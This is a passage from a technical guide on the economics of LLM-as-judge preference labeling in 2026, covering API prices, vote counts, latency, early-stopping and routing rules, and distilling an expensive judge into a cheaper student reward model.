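OpenAI charges the same basic rates as Anthropic for models at these three levels. On November 18, 2026, the price tracker ModelIndex listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 on October 12, 2026.

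The bills could still be very different, because models write different amounts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But GPT-6 Astra also has a "pro" mode that uses far more reasoning at the same price per token. OpenRouter's *OpenAI* listing warns that a typical request in this mode costs several times more and takes much longer. A developer can estimate the full bill by running a few hundred comparisons first and using the token counts the provider bills for, rather than the length of the visible rationales.

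Input can cost more than output when a judge writes only a short answer. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) budgets for judges that read about 600 tokens and write about 30, at $0.00156 per call for the stronger judge and $0.000195 for the cheaper one. These figures match Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro ($2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ($0.25 and $1.50), and input accounts for 77 percent of the cost for both. If the stronger judge wrote a 400-token rationale, its call would cost nearly four times as much.

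Input accounts for even more of the cost when responses are very long. The coding-agent records in Peng and colleagues' test averaged 49,400 tokens, so comparing two would take about 98,800 tokens of input. With Sonnet, eight votes with 400-token rationales would cost $1.61 per comparison without discounts, including only three cents for output. Caching alone would reduce the total to 59 cents. Haiku costs five times its normal rates for the entire request when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so an average pair of these records would leave room for only about 1,200 tokens of instructions before the higher rates applied.

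### What an AI label cost in 2023

The best-known estimate of the cost of AI labels comes from Lee and colleagues. They priced their summary comparisons at the rates for GPT-4 in 2023, which were $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. With 830 tokens of input, a 61-token rationale and two orders, the calculation is

2 · (830 · $0.03 + 61 · $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The estimate for human labeling uses the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, which comes to $0.67 for 304 words. By this estimate, AI labeling was more than ten times cheaper.

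That conclusion holds for one vote, but their own test of voting used 16. Without reuse, 16 votes would have cost $0.91 per comparison, more than the human label, and they agreed with people less than one greedy run did.

The estimate also leaves out the judge's second pass over the prompt, which produced the verdict probabilities. Including it would raise the cost of one vote in both orders to about $0.11, still a sixth of the human price. Lee and colleagues also left out some human costs, such as training annotators or hiring experts.

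At undiscounted November 2026 prices, the same 2023 calculation gives 1.8 cents for Fable, 0.5 cents for Sonnet and 0.02 cents for Haiku. Even sixteen votes from a strong judge like Fable would cost 29 cents, less than one human label cost in 2023.

Cheap AI labels may be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare nine responses to each prompt, which cost ¥0.32 per prompt. Three human annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair of responses, so comparing all 36 pairs would have cost about ¥227 per prompt. (The paper gives about ¥150, which doesn't match its price per pair.) But the AI labels agreed with people only 58.6 percent of the time, and only 48.1 percent on multiple-choice questions, excluding ties.

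They then had the judge check each response's final answer against a reference before comparing the reasoning. Agreement rose to 82.2 percent on multiple-choice questions, from 55.6 to 80.0 percent on math, and by 9.8 points across all tasks. The cost rose by ¥0.03 per prompt, or 9 percent, far less than doubling the number of votes would have added.

### How large AI-labeled datasets are

Published datasets from 2022 to 2024 are somewhat smaller than the million comparisons in the example. The table shows the cost of labeling them with eight Sonnet votes at November 2026 prices, assuming both discounts and the example's token counts.

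| Dataset | Comparisons | Cost with Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | over 40,000 | about $900 |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | 92,000 | about $2,000 |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | 182,831 | about $3,900 |
| *HRLAIF*, all pairs of responses | 666,000 | about $14,400 |

The last dataset has only 18,500 prompts, but it is large because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Judging all 36 pairs in both orders takes 72 runs for a single vote per pair. Scoring each of the nine responses separately would take nine runs, but J1's judges were less accurate this way in a single run, partly because of ties.

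A developer may also label the same data more than once, for example after changing the prompt or the judge. Labeling all million comparisons three times with Fable would cost about $256,000, even with both discounts. Testing changes on a small sample first avoids most of that expense.

### How long the votes take

An offline labeling job can usually wait for batch processing, which halves the price of the labels. PE Collective's April guide, *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026), reports that OpenAI promises batch results within 24 hours and usually delivers them in 1 to 12. Waiting overnight for labels doesn't delay a training run that starts next week.

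How long a single request takes depends mainly on how much the judge writes. AnotherWrapper's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pricing* lists a measured speed of about 26.7 tokens per second for that model. At this speed, a 400-token rationale takes 15 seconds and a 2,400-token rationale takes 90, plus any wait before the first token. These times are rough because speeds vary between models and with server load.

Generating all 3.2 billion tokens one request at a time would take 3.8 years at that speed. With 1,000 requests running at once, it would take about 33 hours, and the 19.2 billion tokens of the longer rationales would take a little over eight days. Providers limit usage by customer tier, so a developer may not be allowed to run that many requests at once. It's worth checking those limits before estimating how long a large job will take.

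Votes on the same comparison can run in parallel, but the label isn't ready until the slowest one finishes. Suppose a vote takes 15 seconds nine times out of ten and a minute otherwise. One vote then takes 19.5 seconds on average. With eight parallel votes, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one is slow, and the average wait rises to about 41 seconds. Running the votes one after another would take 156 seconds on average. Running them in rounds and stopping once the result is clear takes longer than running them all at once but uses fewer tokens.

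A job could also ignore votes that haven't arrived by a deadline. This may bias the labels, because the slow votes are often the ones with the longest rationales. If a judge needs more steps to find a bug than to miss it, a deadline will discard more of the votes in which the judge found the bug.

One long rationale can't be generated in parallel the way several short ones can. Six 400-token rationales can run side by side in about 15 seconds, while a single 2,400-token rationale takes about 90 seconds for the same number of tokens. When time matters more than money, voting over short rationales makes more sense than generating a long one, unless the task requires longer reasoning.

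### A judge inside the training loop

Waiting matters much more when the judge scores responses during reinforcement learning, because the program can't update the chat model until the scores arrive. If the judge takes 90 seconds and the rest of a training step takes 60, the training hardware is idle 60 percent of the time.

Lee and colleagues trained their summarization model for eight passes over about 117,000 posts in batches of 128, or about 7,300 steps if each post gets one response per pass. Each second the trainer waits for the judge at each step would add about two hours to such a run. At 26.7 tokens per second, a 400-token rationale would add about 30 hours and a 2,400-token rationale about 7.6 days, even if the judge scored all 128 responses at once. In practice, most steps would take longer because the trainer would have to wait for the slowest of the 128 requests.

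When they did put a judge in the loop, they avoided most of this delay. They used the smallest PaLM 2 model to save compute, and the program read the probabilities of the scores from 1 to 10 directly, without having the judge write a rationale. In 60 percent of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a chat model trained with a reward model based on the same small judge's labels. This may be because a reward model learns from responses collected before training and becomes less reliable as the chat model's writing changes. A judge in the loop always scores the current responses, but the developer has to pay for new verdicts in every training run, while stored labels can be reused.

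A program can avoid some of the delay by having the chat model write the next group of responses while the judge scores the previous one, but the chat model then learns from responses that a slightly older version of itself wrote. Another option is to train a small reward model on the expensive judge's verdicts, if there are enough responses to score that the savings cover the cost of training it.

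Developers can also pay for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the standard price. At the maximum speed, a 2,400-token rationale would take 36 seconds instead of 90. But fast mode can't be combined with the batch discount, so it costs four times as much as a batch job. In October 2026, OpenAI offered an even faster setting for GPT-6 Astra at $60 for input and $300 for output, 12 times its batch price.

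### How quickly these sums go out of date

OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30, 2026, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output (*Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's forum). GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Without discounts, the million-comparison job with 400-token rationales would have cost $35,200 before the July cut, $7,040 after it and $3,200 with GPT-6 Luna, an 11-fold drop in less than two months. GPT-6 Luna also scored better on benchmarks than the older model.

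A model's price can also stay the same or rise. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed the original GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the same rates Lee and colleagues used in 2023. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 for input and from $3.75 to $7.50 for output, which would raise the cost of the same job from $24,000 to $48,000 before discounts. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists a similar doubling for Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, 2026, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20.

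A developer therefore usually has to change models to benefit from falling costs, which means testing the new judge on the calibration set and refitting any rule for combining its votes. Labels from the old and new judges may also reflect different standards, which is a problem if they are mixed in one training set.

A provider may update a model without announcing it, so the judge can change partway through a job that runs for weeks. In Li's method for detecting this, the judge rescores a fixed set of human-labeled examples at regular intervals. Because the examples never change, a shift in the judge's scores relative to the human labels indicates that the judge has changed. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs.

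## Spending more on some comparisons than on others

A developer who collects nine votes on every comparison spends money on many votes that can't change the label. If the first five verdicts all favor response 1, the other four can't overturn them. The developer can cut this waste by stopping a vote early, by giving more votes to the cases where the judge's answers vary most, or by saving long reasoning for comparisons where a quick verdict looks unreliable.

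### Stopping once the outcome is settled

The safest rule is to stop sampling once no other verdict can catch up with the leader. With at most nine votes and no ties, that happens once five votes agree, so the label is always the same as with all nine. This takes an average of 5.3 votes if the judge gives the same verdict 95 percent of the time, and 7.5 if it's equally likely to give either one.

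Li and Li prove that no rule of this kind can save more than half of the votes. They also show that when the maximum number of votes is large, the rule saves a share of about m/(1 + m), where m is the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers. With two possible verdicts, that is 47 percent at p = 0.95 and 29 percent at p = 0.7. The rule therefore saves the most on comparisons where the judge nearly always gives the same verdict and voting is hardly needed.

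In a replay of stored answers to multiple-choice and math questions, with a limit of 16 votes, the rule saved 28 percent of the calls on one set and 30 percent on the other without changing any result. In live runs, it cut total request time by 26 to 37 percent when requests ran one after another, and by 10 to 22 percent when they ran in groups of four.

Deciding after each vote whether to collect another doesn't work with batch discounts, because the developer has to see the results before ordering more votes. A compromise is to collect five votes on every comparison in one batch, then four more on the comparisons where the five differed.

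### Stopping earlier, at some risk

Other rules stop when the leader will probably win, even though it could still lose. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) aim to find the answer that would win with infinitely many votes. After each answer, their program estimates the odds that the current leader is that winner, and it stops when the odds pass a threshold. If there are two possible verdicts and every value of p is equally likely beforehand, a 3 to 0 lead gives odds of 15 to 1, while a 4 to 1 lead gives only about 8 to 1 despite taking more votes.

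They tested the rule on answers to hard math and science questions. On 500 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B was as accurate with an average of three answers per problem as with a fixed ten, and as accurate with an average of about ten as with a fixed hundred. The rule reduced tokens by less than it reduced answers, because it tends to stop early on easy problems, which have shorter answers. The same may happen with judges if they write longer rationales for close comparisons.

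The next table applies several rules to the earlier example, in which p is 0.95 for 60 percent of comparisons, 0.6 for 20 percent and 0.2 for the rest.

| Rule | Average votes | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always nine votes | 9.0 | 75.1% |
| Five votes, then four more unless all five agree | 6.8 | 75.1% |
| Stop once five agree | 5.9 | 75.1% |
| Stop if the first three agree, otherwise once five agree | 4.3 | 75.0% |
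| Always five votes | 5.0 | 74.7% |
| Always three votes | 3.0 | 74.6% |

The riskier rule costs half as much as nine votes and is 0.1 points less accurate. It is also cheaper and more accurate than always taking five votes. On the comparisons with p = 0.2, though, stopping early mostly produces the wrong label sooner. In Li and Li's tests, stopping rules based on probability saved more calls than the exact rule but changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 results.

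A riskier rule also has to account for the order of the responses. If response 1 appears first in all three initial votes, a judge that favors the first position may give the same answer each time for that reason alone. The program should stop only after an equal number of votes in each order, such as two and two.

Early stopping also distorts soft labels. If each vote has a 0.7 chance of going to the favored response and voting stops once five agree, that response's share of the votes averages 0.73 instead of 0.70. Leaving the last vote out of the count removes this bias entirely.

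A developer who has drawn 20 votes on each calibration comparison can test any stopping rule without running the judge again. A program reads the stored votes in random order, applies the rule, and counts how often the rule's label differs from the label from all 20 votes and from the human label.

### Dividing a budget by variance

Stopping rules treat each comparison separately. Another approach fixes the total number of judge runs and divides them among all the cases. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) do this in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* for a judge that scores single responses. They aim to minimize the largest error in any response's average score.

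If a response's scores have variance σ², the average of n scores has variance σ²/n. Their basic algorithm, ROBIN, always buys the next score for the response with the largest σ²/n. With a total budget of B scores, response i ends up with about

nᵢ = B · σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

Suppose two responses have variances of 4 and 1, and the budget is ten scores. ROBIN gives them eight and two, so both averages have a variance of 0.5. An equal split would give variances of 0.8 and 0.2. For K responses, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, no average is off by more than

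√[(2 · Σσᵢ² / B) · ln(2K/δ)]

If the budget is split equally, the same argument gives a bound with K times the largest variance instead of the sum of the variances. Uneven spending therefore helps most when a few responses have scores that vary much more than the others'.

ROBIN requires the variances, which a developer doesn't know. A second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first collects the same number of scores for every response and estimates the variances from them. It then follows ROBIN's rule using deliberately high estimates, so that it doesn't stop scoring a response too soon. For normally distributed scores, its guarantee has the same form as ROBIN's, but with a larger constant and logarithm.

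Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rated each response 30 times on four qualities, and the algorithms drew from these stored ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the largest error after 50,000 draws was 0.413 when the draws were split equally and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. With an equal split, the error was still 0.291 after 100,000 draws. Across the eight combinations of judge and quality, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 draws had a smaller error than an equal split of 100,000 in four cases, and an error 0.02 to 0.06 larger in the other four.

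These budgets are far larger than those of a normal labeling job. The first phase took about 20 scores per response, so a job with a budget of eight or sixteen would end before the uneven sampling began. The guarantee requires even more, about 385 scores per response with these settings, which exceeds the whole budget. With a shorter first phase of about 11 scores, the error stopped falling, and equal sampling matched it by 50,000 draws. One likely reason is that some responses got nearly identical scores at first, so the algorithm estimated almost no variance and stopped sampling them.

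#### Several judges with different prices

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several judges. For each response, the best judge is the one with the lowest price per score multiplied by variance. Suppose one judge costs $0.01 per score and has a variance of 1, while another costs $0.05 and has a variance of 0.1. A budget of $0.50 buys 50 scores from the first judge, and their average has a variance of 0.02. The same budget buys only 10 scores from the second, but their average has a variance of 0.01.

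Spending on each response should be proportional to price times variance if the goal is to minimize the largest error, and to the square root of that product if the goal is to minimize the total squared error. With one judge and variances of 4 and 1, the split is 4 to 1 for the first goal and 2 to 1 for the second. The second goal suits a labeling job better, since a developer usually cares about errors across the whole dataset.

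Their algorithm also estimates the variances in a first phase, but it adds a fixed margin to each estimated standard deviation, so a response whose early scores are all identical still gets more samples. They prove that with a large enough budget, the algorithm does nearly as well as one that knows the variances, and that no other method can do much better.

The method outperformed equal spending on artificial data and on HelpSteer2 ratings from three judges. However, Lee and colleagues set the same price for all three judges, so the HelpSteer2 test doesn't show what the method gains from price differences. The theory also assumes that every judge's scores average out to the same true score. On HelpSteer2, the error leveled off above zero, which they think may come from judges whose averages differ from the true score.

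### High variance is a poor guide to useful votes

Both methods estimate the average score a judge would give over many runs. If a judge rates a bad response 8 every time, the variance is zero and the methods stop sampling that response, which saves money but leaves the score wrong.

For plain verdicts, the variance of one vote is p(1 − p). This is the same at p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, so allocating votes by variance would give both comparisons the same number, even though more votes help at 0.6 and do harm at 0.4. The variance is highest at p = 0.5, where extra votes achieve nothing, yet such a comparison would get more than five times as many votes as one with p = 0.95.

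People may be divided on these comparisons too. In Yagubyan's test, the judges were inconsistent when both responses were very good. A better estimate of the judge's average isn't very useful if readers are evenly split. Storing a soft label near 0.5 costs less than buying more votes, and makes a reward model less likely to learn a preference that isn't there.

Variance also doesn't measure how uncertain the winner is, which is what matters for a preference label. If one response's scores range from 6 to 10 and the other's from 1 to 5, both vary a lot but the winner is obvious. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a rule closer to measuring this uncertainty in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the rate of some outcome exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one model's response winning more than half the time.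 They then sample the prompt where they expect one more result to most reduce the uncertainty about whether the rate exceeds the threshold.

On the 80 first-turn prompts of MT-Bench, this rule needed less than half as many samples as sampling every prompt equally to estimate how many prompts were above the threshold. It gained little on JailbreakBench, where the tested model refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Each sample in these tests used newly generated responses, though, while a labeling job judges the same two responses again. The rule also doesn't measure whether people would choose the response the judge prefers.

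A developer can use a calibration set to check whether collecting more votes on some comparisons than on others is worthwhile. The developer groups the comparisons by how closely the first few votes were split, then checks whether 20 votes are more accurate than the first few in each group. If accuracy doesn't improve in the closely split group, the extra votes should go elsewhere.

### A cheap verdict first, reasoning where it helps

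Routing changes the kind of judgment used for some comparisons, for example by switching on reasoning, whereas adding votes repeats the same kind. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, RACER, to decide whether the judge should reason before it answers. The network's input is a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses. They trained it on comparisons that the judge had answered both with and without reasoning, using data on which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took. The training objective was to maximize accuracy within an average token budget.

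On comparisons similar to its training data, RACER matched or beat reasoning every time, at about half the cost. With the 4-billion-parameter judge and a budget of four times the cost of never reasoning, it reached 85.8 percent accuracy on three other benchmarks. Another router, RouteLLM-MF, reached 84.7 percent at the same actual cost. In a separate test with this judge, accuracy was 85.5 percent with a budget of twice the cost of never reasoning and 86.7 percent with either three or four times that cost, which suggests that the full budget is unnecessary.

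In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the judge's confidence in a quick verdict to decide whether to have it reason. They trained Qwen3 models to name a winner in the first token, and also to reason before answering when the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt. The program computes two measures of confidence from the first-token probabilities. One is the gap between the two verdicts, |P(A) − P(B)|. The other is high when nearly all the probability is on the two verdicts. The judge reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training comparisons where the quick verdict was correct.

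The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors without being misled by style.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Always reasoning | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Routed | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 84.3% |
| Tokens saved by routing | 39% | 22% | 6% | 23% |
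| Time saved by routing | 44% | 35% | 10% | 27% |

Routing was as accurate as reasoning on every comparison, but how much it saved depended on how many comparisons were easy. The judge skipped reasoning on 46 percent of the comparisons in RewardBench and only 8 percent of those in JudgeBench.

A simpler router that triggers reasoning based only on the gap between the verdicts may offer a better tradeoff. It saved 41 percent of tokens on average, and the judge scored 84.1 percent, 0.1 points below its score with reasoning on every comparison. Adding the second measure mainly made the router choose reasoning more often.

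Routing can also raise accuracy, because reasoning sometimes changes a judge's correct verdict to a wrong one. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 quick verdicts but made 127 correct ones wrong. Wu and colleagues calculate that always picking the right mode would give 90.3 percent accuracy there. No router could be expected to reach that figure, since some of the correct verdicts were luck. Even two independent random guesses between two answers include at least one correct guess 75 percent of the time.

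These triggers need token probabilities, which many commercial judges don't provide. A developer could instead get a verdict without reasoning for each order of the two responses, and use reasoning only when the verdicts disagree. That would catch errors caused by position bias, but not mistakes the judge makes in both orders.

### Choosing which judges to call

The same idea applies to a panel of models. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses human-labeled examples to decide which judges to pay for. The method starts with an empty panel and adds one judge at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the squared error on held-out examples. It stops when the error reduction from the best remaining judge, minus a deduction for that judge's cost, is less than 0.005. It repeats the search within each category of comparison, so a judge can join the panel for one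 category only.

The panels consisted of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Dataset | Best single judge | All seven judges | Selected judges | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| RewardBench | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| Arena100K | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |

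The large gain on LLMBar relies on information that a labeling job wouldn't have. The categories used for LLMBar are the benchmark's own subsets, which separate ordinary comparisons from several kinds of deliberately misleading ones. A developer can sort comparisons by task, but not by whether they will mislead the judge. The selected specialists were also unstable, and even the most common choices appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. A stricter threshold of 0.02 reduced the calls on LLMBar to 2.0 and raised accuracy to 74.4 percent.

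Arena100K, which contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena, is the dataset closest to ordinary preference labeling, and the method stopped after one judge on it. If cost is no concern, calling every judge and fitting the combination to labels is usually better. That approach had a lower squared error than the selected judges in nine of ten settings, but needed two to seven times as many calls.

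### Confident errors and shifting thresholds

A router that relies on the judge's confidence never sends confident mistakes for reasoning. Across Wu and colleagues' three benchmarks, the judge answered 5,687 comparisons without reasoning and got 214 wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those, or 0.4 percent of all comparisons tested. The router sent 61 percent of all comparisons for reasoning and caught about 96 percent of the errors that reasoning could correct. Choosing the same number of comparisons at random would have caught about 61 percent of those errors.

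Confident errors could be more common with a judge that hasn't had this training. To check, a developer can send a random 2 percent of the confident comparisons for reasoning anyway and have people label the ones where the verdict changes. This won't reveal mistakes the judge makes both with and without reasoning, which were 150 of the 214 mistakes here. To find those, people have to label a random sample of the confident verdicts. With 200 labels and an error rate of about 4 percent, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

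Thresholds can also save fewer tokens when the responses change. As a chat model improves, its responses become harder to tell apart, and a fixed threshold sends more comparisons for reasoning. The same thresholds that saved 39 percent of tokens on RewardBench saved 6 percent on JudgeBench. A developer who expected the first figure and got the second would use 54 percent more tokens than planned.

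The number of tokens that reasoning takes can also change from one set of comparisons to another. Zhang and colleagues trained routers on safety comparisons, where reasoning took 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict, and tested them on another set where it took 4.7 times as many. With a budget of twice the tokens needed for direct verdicts alone, a router can send 42 percent of the first set for reasoning. Sending the same share of the second set would take 2.5 times as many tokens as direct verdicts. They reduced the risk of exceeding the budget by giving comparisons that use more tokens more weight in training. That version stayed within budget but was less accurate than the ordinary one.

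A developer who tracks the share of comparisons sent for reasoning and the average tokens per comparison can spot a cost overrun within a batch or two. The developer can then reset the threshold, or always send the same share of comparisons, choosing those with the lowest confidence. A fixed share limits the number sent but doesn't protect accuracy. If a new chat model learns to write responses that fool the quick judge, confidence may stay high while the labels get worse, so each new round of responses needs some fresh human labels.

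## Training a cheap direct labeler on the expensive judge's verdicts

A router keeps calling the expensive judge for as long as the job runs. A developer can instead have the judge label a sample of the comparisons, train a cheaper model to predict those labels, and use that model to label the rest. This is called *distillation*, with the expensive judge as the *teacher* and the cheaper model as the *student*. Many developers already do this when they train a reward model on a judge's labels, which Lee and colleagues note is a form of distillation.

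### From teacher to student

Suppose a developer has a million comparisons to label. Distillation then takes five steps:

1. Draw 50,000 comparisons at random and have the teacher vote on each one in both orders.
2. Combine the votes into one label per comparison.
3. Train the student on most of these labels and set the rest aside for testing.
4. Compare the teacher's and the student's labels with human labels that played no part in the training.
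5. If the student is accurate enough, have it label the other 950,000 comparisons.

The labels set aside in step 3 show how well the student imitates the teacher, but not whether either is right. If the teacher agrees with people on 80 percent of comparisons and the student matches the teacher on 95 percent, the student's human agreement could be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent.

The student is often a scalar reward model. A developer builds one by replacing a language model's last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with a layer that outputs a single number. This model reads each response separately, so it has no position bias, and it can rank nine responses in nine passes instead of making 36 comparisons. A student can also read both responses and output only a verdict. This lets it check one against the other, but the developer again has to run each pair in both orders. A small judge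 that writes a rationale takes more compute per label because it has to generate text, but it can work through a problem before answering.

Some scalar models remain expensive to run. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained scalar models that read both a response and a critique of it. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, a model based on Llama 2 7B scored 75.0 percent on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, up from 54.5 percent without critiques. But GPT-4 Turbo has to write a new critique for every response the Llama model scores.

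### What a 5 to 4 vote teaches

As in any reward model, the gap between a scalar student's scores for the two responses, r₁ − r₂, determines s, its probability that the first is better. If the label gives the first response a probability of q, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[q · ln s + (1 − q) · ln(1 − s)]

Training raises r₁ − r₂ when s is below q and lowers it when s is above q, in proportion to q − s. A 5 to 4 vote for the first response gives q = 5/9, or about 0.56, as a soft label and q = 1 as a hard label, which records only the winner.

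| Gap between scores | Student's probability s | Force with soft label | Force with hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.06 | +0.50 |
| 0.22 | 0.56 | 0 | +0.44 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.40 | +0.05 |

When the judge's votes split 5 to 4, training on the soft label barely changes an undecided student and makes an overconfident one less confident. The hard label gives the undecided student a gradient nine times as large and keeps raising its confidence, however high it already is. After a 9 to 0 vote the two labels are identical, so soft labels don't help when the judge is consistently wrong.

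Hard labels distort the judge's preferences less when each comes from a single vote rather than a majority of several. Suppose the judge favors a certain kind of response with probability 5/9. Over many similar comparisons, about 56 percent of single-vote labels will favor it, and the student will learn roughly that probability. If each label is the majority of nine votes, 63 percent will favor it, and that share approaches 100 percent as the number of votes grows.

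The student can therefore average out random errors across similar comparisons, much as voting does within one comparison. A developer who can afford 450,000 votes might do better to label 450,000 comparisons once each than 50,000 comparisons nine times each. Price also matters, because additional votes on the same comparison cost less when the provider discounts reused input.

The closest experiments on soft and hard labels involve *process reward models*, which score each step of a math solution, and their results differ. In *AURORA* (2025), a language model judged the steps with several different prompts. Taking the majority verdict improved the labels only a little over single prompts, while averaging made them more accurate. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a model completed each solution eight times from every step to estimate whether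 the step was right. With 3 million training examples, soft and hard labels worked about equally well. After a filter removed half the examples, hard labels worked much better than soft ones.

The paper argues that a soft label only adds noise because a step is either right or wrong. That argument applies to comparisons with checkable answers, but not to those where people truly disagree. A developer can train one student on hard labels and another on soft labels, then test both on the calibration set. This takes a second training run but no more votes from the teacher.

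### The break-even point

Distillation has a fixed cost, so it saves money only on large jobs. If the developer buys n teacher labels at price T, pays F for training, and then pays S for each student label, distillation becomes cheaper at

break-even = n + F / (T − S)

If 50,000 teacher labels cost $0.01 each, training costs $1,000 and student labels cost $0.0001 each, distillation breaks even with using the teacher alone at 50,000 + 1,000/0.0099, or about 151,000 comparisons. Labeling a million comparisons costs $1,595 with distillation and $10,000 with the teacher alone.

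The next table keeps the same assumptions but uses the earlier prices for eight votes with 400-token rationales and both discounts.

| Teacher | Price per label | Break-even | Teacher labels all 1 million | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $0.0852 | 62,000 | $85,200 | $5,355 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.0216 | 97,000 | $21,600 | $2,175 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.0011 | 1,040,000 | $1,110 | $1,151 |

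With a teacher as cheap as Haiku, distillation doesn't save money even for a million comparisons. It can still be useful if the student has to score responses quickly during reinforcement learning.

The assumed price of a student label is realistic. Rao and Callison-Burch list $0.042 per million input tokens for the direct labeler Jev and $0.02 for Perplexity's Decider, with no charge for output. Labeling a 2,000-token comparison in both orders would cost $0.00017 with Jev and $0.00008 with the Decider.

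Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 students to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, and their experiment gives a rough guide to training costs. One pass over the 164,000 training examples took about 10 hours on eight A100 processors. Direct labelers needed one or two passes, or 80 to 160 processor-hours, which would cost $160 to $320 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. Judges with rationales needed two or three passes plus reinforcement learning on 32 processors, for a total of 800 to 1,520 processor-hours, or $1,600 to $3,040 at the same price. A training budget of $1,000 would cover several attempts at a direct labeler but not one judge with rationales.

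The calculation leaves out the cost of the human labels in step 4. Collecting 1,000 new labels at $1 each would raise the break-even point from 151,000 to 252,000 comparisons. The calculation also leaves out the cost of lost accuracy. If the student is two percentage points less accurate than the teacher, a million labels will include about 20,000 more errors.

A language model can also turn its judgments into code, which costs almost nothing to run. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) used 80 generated programs to label 20,000 comparisons from two datasets, then trained a small Qwen model on these labels to score responses. The programs cost about one fiftieth as much as labels from GPT-4. On RewardBench, reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher than those trained on GPT-4's.

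### How much accuracy the student loses

Lee and colleagues trained reward models on PaLM 2's labels for three tasks, and trained others on human labels for comparison. The table shows how often each model agreed with people.

| Task | Judge | Student of the judge | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
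| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

On summaries, the student scored 3.8 points lower than the judge, but the judge was tested on easier comparisons, only those on which annotators were confident. Lee and colleagues mention no such filter for the student's test. On dialogue, where they didn't filter comparisons by confidence, the student scored only 1.3 and 2.4 points lower. Even these figures are approximate, because the judge and the student labeled different comparisons.

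A student can also be more accurate than its teacher. The smallest PaLM 2 model's labels for the summaries agreed with people's 62.7 percent of the time, while a student of the same size trained on those labels reached 66.4 percent. This teacher had a severe position bias, and averaging its verdicts over the two orders of the responses often left only a weak preference. A student that reads one response at a time can't learn a preference for a position, and it can combine many weak preferences into a clearer one.

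The most accurate labels didn't produce the most accurate student. With a simple prompt and no rationale, the large judge's agreement on summaries was 76.1 percent, and its student reached 77.9 percent. The detailed prompt with a rationale raised the judge to 78.0 percent, but its student scored only 74.2 percent. People still preferred the summaries of the chat model trained with that student. The student's accuracy may have been lower because rationales push a judge's probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the labels carry less information about which decisions were close. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

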